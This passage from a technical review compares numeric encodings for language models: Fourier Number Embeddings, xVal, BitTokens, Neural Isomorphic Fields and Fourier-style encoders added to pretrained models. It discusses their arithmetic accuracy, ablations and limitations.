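- On the period-10 circle, 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 turns, which is the same position as 0.5. The number head reads 5, which is correct.
- On the period-100 circle, 0.47 + 0.38 = 0.85 of a turn. The head expects 0.8 for the digit 8 and 0.9 for the digit 9, so the point is exactly halfway between them.

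For 47 + 39 = 86, the point would be at 0.86, and the head would output 96. To get the right answer, the model has to remove the units digit's contribution, here 0.06 of a turn. Without this correction, the tens digit is right only when the units digit is between 0 and 4. In the paper's example, 18 + 64 = 82, the uncorrected point is at 0.82, which happens to be close enough to 0.8.

The design causes this mismatch because the input code places a number by its whole remainder, while the output code uses a single digit. Even copying 47 requires a correction from 0.47 of a turn in the input to 0.4 in the output.

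The correction for each digit is a tenth of the angle on the next smaller circle, and it doesn't change smoothly as the point moves around that circle. When the units digit goes from 9 to 0, its point moves by one ordinary step, but the correction drops from 0.09 of a turn to 0. The network therefore needs something closer to a table of cases than a rotation.

FoNE makes it easy to combine two numbers, but carries still matter when the model reads the digits of the result. The sums 399,999 and 400,000 have different first digits, but their points are almost identical on the two largest circles, so the model needs the smaller circles to tell them apart. Reading the exact digits can therefore still depend on a long chain of nines.

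### Accuracy, data and time

Zhou and colleagues trained much smaller models with the same architecture as Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. Their standard model had 37.55 million parameters. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and at this model's width their embeddings take up about 33 million of those parameters, which leaves fewer than 5 million for the layers that do the arithmetic.

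The experiments compared FoNE with three other ways of representing numbers: one token per digit, Llama's usual subword tokens of up to three digits, and xVal. Each data set had 720,000 training problems and 200,000 test problems, except for 3-digit multiplication, which had half as many. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The table gives exact-match accuracy and the time for one pass through the decimal addition training data.

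| | FoNE | Digit tokens | Subword tokens | xVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-digit decimal addition | 100% | 99.85% | 97.94% | 0.44% |
| 5-digit subtraction | 100% | 99.71% | 91.66% | 3.41% |
| 4-digit multiplication | 98.56% | 81.21% | 8.05% | 0% |
| Tokens for the longest decimal | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Training time per pass | 3 min 18 s | 11 min 48 s | 6 min 46 s | 3 min 17 s |

These figures are the same in the first version, from February 2025, and the final one, published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. With this much training data, digit tokens are nearly as accurate as FoNE on addition and subtraction, but much less accurate on multiplication.

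The final abstract also reports that FoNE reached 100% accuracy on more than 100,000 test examples across addition, subtraction and multiplication. The multiplication result is for 3-digit numbers and was not perfectly stable, as the paper's ablation runs scored between 99.91% and 99.99%.

On 6-digit decimal addition, FoNE passed 99% accuracy with 6,400 training examples, while digit and subword tokens needed 409,600, or 64 times as many. 6,400 examples are plausibly enough to learn column addition, because that many random sums include each of the 200 possible inputs to a column about 32 times on average. The digit-token model gets the same columns, so it must need the extra examples to learn something other than the addition table, such as how to find the matching digits.

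FoNE also works in very small networks. With 200,000 training examples, a single-layer model with 8.31 million parameters reached 97% on decimal addition, and one with 26.62 million reached 100%. The 26.62-million-parameter model also did better than the full Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on the same task. Llama is nearly 40 times larger, but it had to produce its answers in subword tokens, so size is only one of several differences between the two models.

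Using one token per number is also about 3.6 times faster than using digit tokens. In tables from WikiTableQuestions, a question-answering data set, the numbers took up 149 tokens on average with FoNE and 330 with digit tokens. xVal is just as fast as FoNE, so the speedup comes from the token count rather than the circles.

FoNE also outperformed Number Token Loss, which keeps ordinary tokens but adds a penalty based on how far the predicted digit or number is from the right one. On 4-digit addition, FoNE scored 98.6% with 5,000 examples, while the best Number Token Loss model scored 97.4% with 50,000. On 3-digit multiplication with 75,000 examples, the scores were 89.3% and 16.3%.

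However, these baselines look unstable. One setting went from 0.9% to 96.3% on addition as the data grew from 5,000 to 25,000 examples, while another stayed between 41% and 52% at every size. A heavier penalty generally gave worse results, but the comparison included no model without the penalty. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well digit tokens can do when properly trained.

### Numbers with up to 60 digits

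Double-precision arithmetic stores only about 15 digits exactly, so it can't produce accurate angles for much longer numbers. Zhou and colleagues therefore split a long number into groups of five digits, compute a separate code for each group, and place the codes side by side in one vector. A 60-digit number has 12 groups and needs 120 values, but it is still a single token.

Zhou and colleagues generated 20 million sums with every combination of input lengths, following McLeish and colleagues, and trained an eight-layer model for about a day on one graphics card. The model produced each whole answer in one step and averaged 97.42% accuracy on sums of up to 60 digits. On the project page, they also report 98.4% for sums of up to 50 digits.

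Splitting the number loses part of the advantage described above, because the larger circles include the smaller digits only within a group. When a model adds 1 to 99,999, every circle in the first group returns to zero, but the angles in the second group don't change, even though the answer has a 1 there. The network has to detect this carry and pass it to the next group, and in a 60-digit sum it may have to do so 11 times.

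This result also doesn't show length generalization, because the model was trained on numbers of up to 60 digits. FoNE on its own has no obvious way to handle numbers longer than those in training. Each place value has its own entries in the vector, so the weights that compute the thousands digit are separate from those for the millions. A model trained only on 6-digit numbers has not learned to use the entries for the eighth digit. Position coupling and Abacus embeddings avoid this by using one token per digit, which lets the same weights handle every column.

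### Which periods matter

Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that pretrained models have peaks at periods 2, 2.5 and 5 as well as 10. FoNE uses only 10 and its powers. To test this choice, the FoNE team trained models with other sets of base periods.

| Base periods | Decimal addition | Integer addition | Multiplication | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.99% | 100% |
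| 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.95% | 100% |
| 5 | 1.52% | 1.55% | 3.67% | 4.64% |
| 7 | 3.64% | 0.02% | 1.91% | 0.24% |

Adding periods 2 and 5 made no real difference, but three of the four tasks were already at 100%, so accuracy on them could not improve. A test with less training data would have been more informative. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shorter periods make the representation in pretrained models more robust, and this ablation is not evidence for or against that.

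The collapse with period 5 happens because a circle with that period puts any two digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, at the same point. The errors fit this explanation exactly. One model answered 6201.003 when the correct sum was 1756.008, and every wrong digit is off by 5.

A model that did everything else correctly but guessed between the two digits in each pair would get all six digits right 1/64 of the time, or 1.56%. Accuracies on the two addition tasks were 1.52% and 1.55%, so apparently the models had learned to add, but the code then discarded the information needed to write the answer. The next larger circle, with period 50, separates 2 from 7 in the input. But if the number head also uses period 5, as the errors suggest, it gives both digits the same score whatever the model has computed.

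The same applies to period 7, which can't separate 0 from 7, 1 from 8 or 2 from 9. These failures show that a code must keep all ten digits apart, but not that Fourier codes are better than other codes that do so.

A wider test of bases 7 to 13 mostly agrees with this. Addition accuracy was 17.66% at base 7, 40.91% at base 8 and 65.49% at base 9, rising as fewer digits share a point. It reached 100% at base 10, 99.99% at base 11 and 99.78% at base 12, where every digit has its own point. But it dropped to 1.06% at base 13, although 13 points are more than enough for ten digits. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to digits becoming harder to distinguish in large bases. This seems unlikely, because the spacing between points shrinks by only a thirteenth from base 12 to base 13. A failed training run would better explain the sudden drop.

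The team also rewrote the numbers in base 5. Period 5 now reached 100% after only six passes through the data, while periods 2, 3 and 4 stayed below 1%. They conclude that FoNE works best when its periods match the base of the numbers. However, period 8 scored 99.97% in the same test, so an exact match isn't necessary. Period 7 can also separate the five digits but reached only 16.38%, which again suggests that some of these runs failed for other reasons.

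### Plain digits instead of circles

The most direct test of the circles was an ablation that replaced them with the digits themselves, so 567 became the vector (5, 6, 7). After a search for the best learning rate and 100 passes through the data, this version scored 99.3% on 6-digit decimal addition, a score FoNE beat after six passes.

Plain digits came within a point of FoNE's accuracy on addition and beat the subword tokens, so a model can reach most of that accuracy without periodic features. But encoding numbers as points on circles made learning much faster.

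Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to normalization, and their examples support this. The model answered 883.888 instead of 993.999, and 748.785 instead of 849.895. In both cases, every 8 or 9 in the correct answer came out one too low, while the 3, 4 and 5 were correct. This would happen if the whole vector shrank by about 7% before rounding. Five of the six listed errors fit a uniform shrinkage of 6% to 8%.

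But the plain-digit model also had a different output and loss. It predicted each digit as a quantity and was trained on squared error, while FoNE chooses between ten classes. FoNE's choice depends only on the direction of its output, so shrinking that output uniformly does no damage. Some of FoNE's advantage over plain digits may therefore come from how it outputs numbers rather than how it encodes them as input.

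### What else changes with the embedding

The main comparisons have the same problem on a larger scale, because switching from digit tokens to FoNE changes several parts of the system at once.

| | FoNE | Digit tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per number | 1 | One per digit, plus any decimal point |
| Place value | Each digit has fixed entries in the vector | The model has to work it out from positions |
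| Output | All digits in one step, with ten scores for each | One token at a time, with a score for every token in the vocabulary |
| Loss | Average over the digits of the number | Usual loss for predicting the next token |
| Number vectors | Computed from a formula | Learned from examples |

Any of these could account for part of the gain. Fixed entries for each place value probably matter a lot, because they remove the alignment problem that Abacus embeddings and position coupling were designed to solve.

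xVal also uses a single token per number, but its exact-match accuracy was close to zero, so a single token isn't enough on its own. xVal predicts values by regression, though, so its answers can be close without being exact, and exact-match accuracy counts those as wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared the methods on R², which measures how well the predictions follow the true values. xVal did well on R², but FoNE still beat it on most tasks.

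The ablations don't include a stricter control, which would keep FoNE's single token, number head and loss but replace each point on a circle with an arbitrary learned vector for that digit in that place. If such a model learned just as quickly, FoNE's advantage would come from the layout of the encoding, not the circles.

Some of the smaller experiments come closer to a fair test of the embedding. In one, the model received three whole numbers between 0 and 1,000, *a*, *b* and *c*, and had to decide whether 1.5*a* − 2*b* + 0.5*c* was greater than 10. The answer is yes or no, so the model doesn't need a number head. Nearly all the numbers are single tokens in Llama's tokenizer, so the sequences have about the same length. FoNE still reached higher accuracy with less data than ordinary embeddings, xVal and a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B.

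This is good evidence that FoNE's input vectors help by themselves. A model with ordinary embeddings starts with about a thousand unrelated random vectors and has to learn each number's place from examples. But any encoding that puts the numbers in order might give much of the same benefit, if the order survives normalization.

The results on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder of x + y after division by some number, are harder to interpret. FoNE scored 100% for eight of nine divisors and 99.27% for the other. Standard tokens scored 99.99% for divisors of 60 and 113, but 0.89% for 97 and 11.36% for 257. The much better score for 113 than for 97 doesn't fit neatly with Zhou and colleagues' claim that FoNE's advantage is greatest for large divisors. This pattern suggests that training with standard tokens sometimes fails to find a solution. FoNE's consistency is still notable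 because its circles have periods of 10, 100 and so on, and none has a period of 97.

The team also combined FoNE with Abacus embeddings, using Abacus to represent each digit's place and FoNE to represent the digit itself. They went back to one token per digit, with the units first, and replaced each digit's learned embedding with its FoNE code. They trained an eight-layer model on sums of up to 10 digits and then had it add numbers of up to 50 digits. The combination was more accurate than Abacus alone with each of three random seeds.

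Both versions had the same number of tokens and the same place-value labels, so neither shorter sequences nor better alignment can explain the improvement. The circular arrangement of the digits is a plausible cause, since adding two digits and dropping the carry is a rotation on a circle with ten positions. But the FoNE vectors also differ from learned ones in scale and are fixed from the start, and either difference could affect training. Three seeds are few for a task whose results vary so much between runs, but this is the only FoNE experiment that tests numbers much longer than those in training.

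## BitTokens, a binary code tested against Fourier embeddings

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest direct test of FoNE so far. It compares five ways of representing numbers, including the team's own rival code, BitTokens, on tasks from sorting to division, with decimals of up to 15 significant digits. BitTokens represents a number by the bits a computer uses to store it, while FoNE encodes a whole number as points on circles. BitTokens got 97.8% of multiplications exactly right and FoNE got 16.4%. Zhou and colleagues had reported 98.56% for FoNE on 4-digit multiplication, and the difference between the two FoNE results needs explaining.

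The paper is the published version of *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, mentioned earlier for its view of FoNE. The team wanted to encode each number as a single token because large commercial models needed thousands of reasoning tokens for one hard calculation.

### xVal and the nine requirements

*xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) proposed the simplest single-token code. It multiplies one learned vector, shared by all numbers, by the number's value, so 3 becomes 3 times that vector and 3.1 becomes 3.1 times it. An output head predicts the answer as a single number, and training penalizes the squared error. A small change in an input number therefore causes only a small change in the output.

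xVal suits measurements better than exact arithmetic. When Golkar and colleagues trained models to forecast surface temperatures, xVal had a mean squared error of 0.0043, against 0.0045 for the best of four text-based encodings, and it trained in 9 hours instead of 19. Some of the text-based models often predicted 0.1 for values close to 1, because they combined the most common digits in the data with the most common exponent.

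The values in xVal have to stay between about −5 and 5 because normalization layers rescale vectors. As a result, two 15-digit numbers that differ only in the last digit have almost identical vectors. Golkar and colleagues also describe a version that widens the range by using several vectors, each sensitive to a different order of magnitude.

Kreitner and colleagues set out nine requirements for a single-token code and judged xVal, FoNE and BitTokens by them.

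| Requirement | What it asks for | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token efficiency | One token for every number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uniqueness | One code per value, which decodes back to that value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Structure | Codes that reflect numerical order and distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale | The full range and precision needed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Normalization | No loss of information when layers rescale vectors | Only from −5 to 5 | Yes | Yes |
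| Numerical stability | Accuracy with low-precision values | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | Smooth change with the number's value | Yes | Yes | Not strictly |
| Robustness | Correct decoding despite noise | Not rated | Yes | Yes |
| Arithmetic | Learnable rules for the basic operations | No | No | Yes |

Their case against FoNE therefore rests on the last requirement, and mainly on multiplication.

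### Multiplying on circles

Adding numbers adds their angles, but multiplication has no such rule. On the period-10 circle, 7 is at 0.7 of a turn and 8 is at 0.8, while their product, 56, is at 0.6. The network would have to make the 0.7 turn eight times (8 × 0.7 = 5.6 turns, which ends at 0.6), using the 8 as a quantity rather than an angle.

Kreitner and colleagues prove a two-part proposition about this. The first part gives a minimum for how much of each input the network has to read. If the code must distinguish N numbers and each of its components can take P distinct values, computing any one circle of the product requires reading at least log N / log P components from each factor. For 10¹⁵ numbers and components with 1,000 distinct values, the minimum is five.

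This is too strong as a claim about every circle when the numbers are whole. The products 7 × 8, 17 × 8 and 17 × 28 all end in 6, because the last digit depends only on the period-10 circle of each factor. The proof assumes that changing one factor changes the result for some value of the other, but changing a factor by a multiple of 10 never changes the last digit of the product. The bound is more realistic for leading digits and for numbers with many decimal places. Even then, it is only a mild obstacle for a transformer, because each neuron in a feed-forward layer can take the entire vector as input.

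The second part is about the computation itself. Multiplying 47 by 38 digit by digit takes these steps:

- Decode the digits 4, 7, 3 and 8 from the circles.
- Multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other and add the products that belong to the same column. The units column is 7 × 8 = 56, the tens column is 4 × 8 + 7 × 3 = 53, and the hundreds column is 4 × 3 = 12. Mathematicians call this a convolution.
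- Carry. The 56 leaves 6 and carries 5, the tens become 58, which leaves 8 and carries 5, and the hundreds become 17. The answer is 1,786.
- Encode the answer as points on circles again.

Kreitner and colleagues show that multiplying before decoding doesn't help, because it needs the same decoding and also magnifies rounding errors. They conclude that a sinusoidal code offers no shortcut for multiplication.

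Digit tokens and bits also require the convolution and the carries, though. A circular code adds only the decoding and re-encoding, which may be modest extra work. For example, the tens digit of 47 is ten times its position on the period-100 circle minus its position on the period-10 circle, or 4.7 − 0.7 = 4. A network receives cosines and sines instead of positions, so it still has to learn something equivalent, but two neighbouring circles are enough. Re-encoding is also simpler in FoNE than in the proposition, because FoNE's number head uses a separate point for each digit.

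The proposition therefore describes a difficulty in multiplying from circles, but it doesn't rule out a network learning to do so. The 98.56% result on 4-digit multiplication shows that a network can, at least for short numbers.

Kreitner and colleagues also tried encoding the logarithm of each number. This makes multiplication easy, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the angles add. In base 10, the logarithms of 2 and 3 are about 0.301 and 0.477, and their sum, 0.778, is the logarithm of 6. But addition becomes hard. The logarithm of 2 + 3 is 0.699, and a network can compute it only by undoing both logarithms, adding, and taking the logarithm again. They then tried encoding each number both ways and letting the model choose between the two codes, but they couldn't get this to work.

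### A number as 64 bits

BitTokens uses the standard format in which computers store decimals, the 64-bit floating-point number. The format writes a number as

(−1)^s × (1 + f) × 2^(E − 1023)

where s is one sign bit, E is an 11-bit exponent, and f is a fraction with 52 bits, called the significand.

For example, −6.5 equals −1.625 × 2². Its sign bit is 1. The exponent field holds 2 + 1,023 = 1,025, or 10000000001 in binary. The fraction is 0.625 = 1/2 + 1/8, so the significand starts with 101 and continues with 49 zeros.

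Kreitner and colleagues turn each 0 into −1, keep each 1, and give each bit its own entry in the vector. They append the bits of the reciprocal, here −1/6.5, to help with division, and fill the remaining entries with zeros. They then add the result to a learned vector that marks the token as a number. The output head computes a probability for every bit and rounds it to 0 or 1. The loss treats each bit as a separate yes-or-no question and weights them all equally.

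This loss is why BitTokens doesn't strictly meet the continuity requirement. In four-bit binary, 7 is 0111, 8 is 1000 and 3 is 0011. If the right answer is 7, predicting 8 gets all four bits wrong, while predicting 3 gets only one wrong. Kreitner and colleagues report that their models handled this.

The same problem casts some doubt on the "yes" for structure, because the code reflects numerical distance poorly. In the 64-bit format, 7 and 8 also differ in four bits, but 7 and 28 differ in only one, as do 7 and −7.

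BitTokens have the advantage that the model can read each bit directly. To multiply two floating-point numbers, the model adds the exponents, multiplies the significands and compares the signs. Multiplying two bits is simple because the product is 1 only if both are 1. Aligning numbers for addition is harder than in FoNE, because the model first has to shift one significand by the difference between the exponents, whereas each FoNE circle always stands for the same place value.

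### Five encodings on the same tasks

The team trained six-layer models based on GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, from scratch. They generated 30 million training problems for each task, with numbers from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in size, and mixed in ordinary web text. Every model had a budget of 10 billion tokens. FoNE used 17 circles for digits before the decimal point and 32 for digits after it, and negative numbers needed a separate minus token. The table gives exact-match accuracy for models trained on all six tasks and text together.

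| Task | Subword tokens | Digit tokens | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest or largest number | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.1% | 85.9% | 99.9% |
| Choose the interval that contains a number | 99.3% | 99.2% | 32.4% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Sort a list | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0% | 57.4% | 99.8% |
| Addition and subtraction | 92.6% | 96.2% | 0.2% | 76.7% | 97.7% |
| Multiplication | 29.0% | 78.4% | 3.0% | 16.4% | 97.8% |
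| Division | 37.9% | 51.4% | 1.3% | 13.6% | 98.2% |

BitTokens has a large lead on multiplication and division. The equal token budget accounts for some of its lead over digit tokens. A multiplication problem takes about 50 tokens with one token per digit and about 8 with BitTokens, so the same budget covers about six times as many problems. Any equally short code would have this benefit, so it can't explain the lead over FoNE, whose sequences are almost as short.

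BitTokens models were also better at predicting text, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 48.8, compared with 64.2 for digit tokens and 79.8 for FoNE. This is probably because training gave more time to whichever tasks a model was worst at, so a model that learned to do arithmetic well early on had more time left for text. When the team trained models on text alone, the perplexities were between 28.3 and 32.6 for all five encodings.

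### Why FoNE scored so low

Kreitner and colleagues also trained a separate model for each task. FoNE scored 32.8% on multiplication when trained on that task alone and 30.0% when trained on the mixture of tasks, so learning several tasks at once is not the main cause of its low score. The score is roughly the share of the 15 significant digits that the model gets right before its first error.

The length of the numbers matters much more. Zhou and colleagues tested factors of 3 and 4 digits and counted *a* × *b* and *b* × *a* as one problem. There are only about 500,000 possible 3-digit problems, and the training set had 360,000 of them, so near-perfect accuracy on 3-digit problems is weak evidence that the model learned a general method. The 4-digit result is much stronger evidence, because the 720,000 training problems cover only about 1.4% of the possible pairs.

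Kreitner and colleagues tested multiplication on problems whose two factors had between 2 and 34 significant digits combined, with all totals equally likely. A model that solved every problem with a total of up to 8 digits, such as two 4-digit numbers, and no longer ones would score about 21%. With a limit of 7 digits, it would score about 18%. FoNE scored 16.4%, which is close to both, so the two papers' results for FoNE may be consistent. This is only a rough check because Kreitner and colleagues don't break FoNE's results down by length.

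FoNE also had a problem unrelated to multiplication. It got only 85.9% on finding the smallest or largest number, where it had to write the number out. Comparing numbers was evidently not the difficulty, because FoNE was almost perfect at choosing the right interval, where the answer is a letter.

Results from the separately trained models also support this. FoNE scored 90.9% on finding the smallest or largest number and 71.8% on sorting lists of two to five numbers. A model that copies each number correctly 90.9% of the time, with independent errors, should get about 72% of such lists right. Even copying a number requires FoNE's correction from whole remainders to single digits, and with 15 significant digits, the network has many chances to make a mistake. The same mistakes would lower its arithmetic scores.

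The training settings may also have contributed. Zhou and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each encoding, whereas Kreitner and colleagues list one set of learning rates. FoNE scored only 76.7% on addition, even though addition suits its circular encoding, so it is reasonable to suspect poor tuning.

### What BitTokens needs to work

The results for BitTokens depend heavily on three choices. One is curriculum learning, which starts with easy problems and adds harder ones as the model improves. Without it, BitTokens lost most of its advantage. The table shows the approximate share of correct leading digits, again for models trained on all the tasks together.

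| | Digit tokens | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, with curriculum | 89.3% | 30.0% | 99.1% |
| Multiplication, without | 48.4% | 28.5% | 38.5% |
| Division, with curriculum | 68.1% | 27.5% | 98.9% |
| Division, without | 56.0% | 30.0% | 37.6% |

Without the curriculum, digit tokens were better than BitTokens at both tasks and slightly better at addition. The curriculum barely helped FoNE. BitTokens therefore lets a model learn a good method, but the model doesn't reliably find it when trained on a random mix of problems.

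The second choice is the reciprocal. Dividing by 6.5 is the same as multiplying by 1/6.5, so the encoder does the hardest part of a division before the model sees the problem. When the team removed the reciprocal, the share of correct leading digits on division fell from 99.5% to 35.1% in models trained on division alone. Under the same conditions, digit tokens reached 77.3% and FoNE 23.6%, both without a reciprocal, so the division results are better evidence for the reciprocal than for the binary code.

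The choice of base also matters, mainly for multiplication and division. When BitTokens used base 10 instead of base 2, scores fell from 99.2% to 52.6% on multiplication and from 98.1% to 43.7% on division, but only from 99.0% to 93.7% on addition. Much of this is probably because a table of digit products has 100 entries in base 10 and four in base 2.

This ablation weakens the argument that circles are the main problem. FoNE, which uses base 10, scores 30.0% on multiplication, 69 points below BitTokens. Changing only the base of BitTokens lowers its score by 47 points. A circular code with periods 2, 4, 8 and so on would show how much of the gap remains with the same base, but Kreitner and colleagues don't report one.

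### Averages, where digit tokens win

Exponentiation, averages and standard deviations combine several operations, and including them in the training mixture hurt performance on the other tasks. Kreitner and colleagues therefore trained separate models for these three tasks. No encoding got more than 45% of the leading digits right on exponentiation or standard deviations. On averages, subword tokens reached 97.6% and digit tokens 96.5%, compared with 53.4% for BitTokens and 44.4% for FoNE.

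BitTokens did well when the numbers in a list started with the same digits, as in 5231.41, 5231.67 and 5231.92, because only the last few digits affect the calculation. It did badly on lists such as 0.0041, 52.31 and 8417.9.

Kreitner and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the number of steps available. A single-token model has to finish the whole calculation in one pass through its six layers. A model that writes a 15-digit answer one digit at a time makes 15 passes, or 90 layers, and can use the digits it has already written to work out the rest. This explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it, which they could have done by giving BitTokens extra steps before the answer. If it is right, single-token numbers take little compute and do poorly on longer calculations for the same reason, which is that the model makes only one pass per number.

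### Numbers too long for the format

A 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 decimal digits. Beyond 2⁵³, which is 9,007,199,254,740,992, it can't represent every whole number. The next one, ending in 993, gets the same code as a neighbour. BitTokens therefore can't exactly encode most of the 20-digit numbers in the Abacus training data, let alone add 100-digit ones. A longer format would raise this limit but not remove it.

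*Neural Isomorphic Fields*, which points out this loss, instead learns the operations together with the embeddings. A small transformer reads a number's digits and produces a vector with 52 slots of ten entries each. There is one slot for each place value, plus three spare slots. Two other networks take the vectors for *a* and *b* and produce those for *a* + *b* and *a* × *b*. All three networks train together so that calculating with the vectors gives the same results as calculating with the numbers.

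Addition was exact in 100.00% of the tests (rounded) and multiplication in 99.98%, on numbers of up to 25 digits, mostly much shorter. Chains of ten additions were correct 99.8% of the time. Versions with more slots and four entries per slot worked for numbers of up to 200 digits, as long as neither the whole part nor the decimal part was longer than in training.

The multiplication network's designers built it to read the digit in each slot, collect the pairs of digits that belong to each column, add them up and carry. These are essentially the steps in the proposition of Kreitner and colleagues. The designers also supervised the intermediate results during training, and without that supervision, accuracy on multiplication fell to 10.0%.

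In a comparison on numbers of up to 10 digits, the new embeddings got 100% of multiplications right, FoNE 32.9% and xVal 0.1%. But FoNE and xVal had to use generic networks for the operations, because the special multiplication network needs slots. The same generic design got only 3.0% right with the new embeddings, so the comparison is weak evidence about the embeddings themselves.

A second experiment is fairer to FoNE. A four-layer transformer learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 12 digits, with one token per digit. Each input number also had a vector, and as the model wrote each digit of the answer, it received the vector entries for that digit's column and the column before it. This design therefore supplies the column information that attention heads look up in position coupling. The table shows exact-match accuracy by the length of the longer number.

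| Input | 12 digits | 16 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit tokens only | 92.5% | 0% | 0% |
| With plain digit codes | 99.0% | 98.5% | 89.0% |
| With FoNE, exact angles | 98.0% | 95.0% | 88.5% |
| With FoNE, angles from 64-bit numbers | 98.5% | 95.0% | 0% |
| With the learned embeddings | 99.5% | 98.0% | 92.5% |

The plain code has ten entries per digit, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so it contains no circles. It did as well as FoNE at 20 digits, which suggests the gain on long numbers came from lining up the columns. Each score comes from one run with 200 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. FoNE's score of zero with 64-bit numbers reflects the same loss of digits that affects BitTokens.

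Circles appeared in the learned embeddings even though nothing prescribed them. In three training runs, waves with periods 10 and 5 accounted for 87% to 95% of the variation between the vectors for the ten digits, and in one run the digits formed a ring in order from 0 to 9. The networks for the operations included sine and cosine units, which may have encouraged this pattern.

*Neural Isomorphic Fields* also puts the frozen operations inside Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and trains the model to choose which numbers to combine. On word problems with numbers of 14 to 20 digits, the model scored 39.7%, compared with 12.0% with the operations switched off. On ordinary school problems with larger numbers, of up to seven digits, switching them off made almost no difference because the language model could already do those sums.

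## Number embeddings in general-purpose language models

Most of the gains described so far come from small models that do little besides arithmetic. A general-purpose language model also has to read dates, prices and phone numbers, and it already has a way of handling them. Kreitner and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a number encoding can coexist with text. When they trained models on web text alone, all five number encodings gave similar results. But they used small models and left larger ones, word problems and the recall of numerical facts to future work.

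### Finding the numbers in a text

A single-token code needs software that finds each number before the model reads the text. Kreitner and colleagues use a search pattern that matches an optional minus sign followed by a zero, a decimal, or a whole number that doesn't start with zero. The pattern is enough for their arithmetic problems, but it would break up or change many numbers in everyday text.

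| Text | Numbers the pattern finds |
|---|---|
| 1,234 | 1 and 234 |
| 007 | 0, 0 and 7 |
| 3.50 | 3.5 |
| 2026-10-07 | 2026, −10, −0 and 7 |
| 192.168.0.1 (an internet address) | 192.168, 0 and 0.1 |
| 6.02e23 | 6.02 and 23 |

The last case is deliberate, because Kreitner and colleagues think the choice of scientific notation may carry meaning. More rules could fix the splitting, but not the loss of formatting. The numbers 3.50 and 3.5 have the same value, so a code computed from the value can't distinguish them. The same problem affects the output, where the model has to choose how many digits to write. A price needs two decimal places, while 10/3 could be written with any number of them. Kreitner and colleagues suggest separate tokens for integers and decimals, which would help the model choose whether to write decimal places, but not how many.

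Many numbers in text aren't quantities. Two postcodes may differ by only 1 and have nothing else in common. A pretrained model's vectors for 1945 may also reflect what it has learned about that year, which a formula can't supply. Even quantities can be ambiguous. *HF-SID* (2026), which feeds data about places into a language model, points out that 0.5 could be a rating or a visit count, so it adds information about the type of number. Ordinary text often lacks the field labels that a database has.

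A trained model's output is harder to change than its input. The model writes numbers with tokens from its vocabulary, so a number head is a new layer that it must learn when to use. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) keeps the digits as text and puts an extra token carrying the number's value before them. For input, software can compute that value from the digits. When the model generates the extra token, it hasn't generated the digits yet, so the design uses a vector computed from the model's hidden state instead.

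Ni uses the term "Pretrained-Model Constraint" for the general problem that changes to tokens or architecture that work well in models trained from scratch often can't be applied to pretrained models, or don't help them. Ni bases this on earlier papers rather than a new experiment, and estimates that adding xVal to a pretrained model would take about as much compute as pretraining. But for a narrow task such as addition, adding a number encoder has taken much less.

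### Replacing the digits or adding to them

Barman and colleagues attached a Fourier-style encoder to six pretrained models and trained each on 50,000 sums. They started from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 can't prove from those sums that "plus" means addition. It could mean "quus", which gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Similarly, correct sums at trained lengths don't prove that a model has learned addition, so the team tested the models on longer numbers.

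The encoder turns a number x into the vector

num(x) = W φ(x) + MLP(log₁₀(|x| + 1)) + e(x)

Here φ(x) contains cosine-sine pairs whose periods are powers of ten, from 0.001 to 10¹² by default, and W is a learned matrix. The second term is a small neural network that encodes the number's rough size, and e(x) is a learned vector for its sign.

In the three smallest models, this vector replaces the digits. A separate decoder writes the answer, starting with the units. The decoder also receives the input digits already sorted into columns, so 372 and 158 arrive as (2, 7, 3) and (8, 5, 1), with labels for each digit's column and the number it belongs to.

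The other three models keep the digits in the text. Each adds g × num(x), where g is a learned weight, to the embedding of every token in the number and writes its answer as ordinary text. Extra training losses encourage the hidden states to encode information such as the answer's length and the carries.

The baseline was the same model trained on the sums as plain text. The table shows exact-match accuracy, averaged over three runs, first for the baseline and then for the model with the encoder.

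| Model | Encoder vector | Longest training numbers | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Replaces digits | 6 digits | 30.18% → 99.50% | 0% → 58.34% | 0% → 1.36% |
| OPT-125M | Replaces digits | 6 digits | 36.42% → 100% | 0% → 58.96% | 0% → 1.47% |
| SmolLM-135M | Replaces digits | 6 digits | 94.67% → 99.30% | 15.85% → 59.27% | 0% → 1.47% |
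| Llama-3.2-1B | Added to digits | 15 digits | 94.44% → 97.69% | 0.10% → 26.65% | 0% → 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Added to digits | 20 digits | 76.12% → 98.50% | 0% → 73.40% | 0% → 10.35% |
| Lucie-7B | Added to digits | 30 digits | 98.60% → 99.11% | 13.60% → 33.55% | 2.29% → 8.18% |

Both designs helped at trained lengths and slightly beyond them, but neither generalized far. Adding the vector gave the best score on the longest numbers, 10.35%. However, Barman and colleagues never tried both designs on the same model, and two extra digits are a much larger relative increase over 6 digits than over 20, so the scores don't show which design is better.

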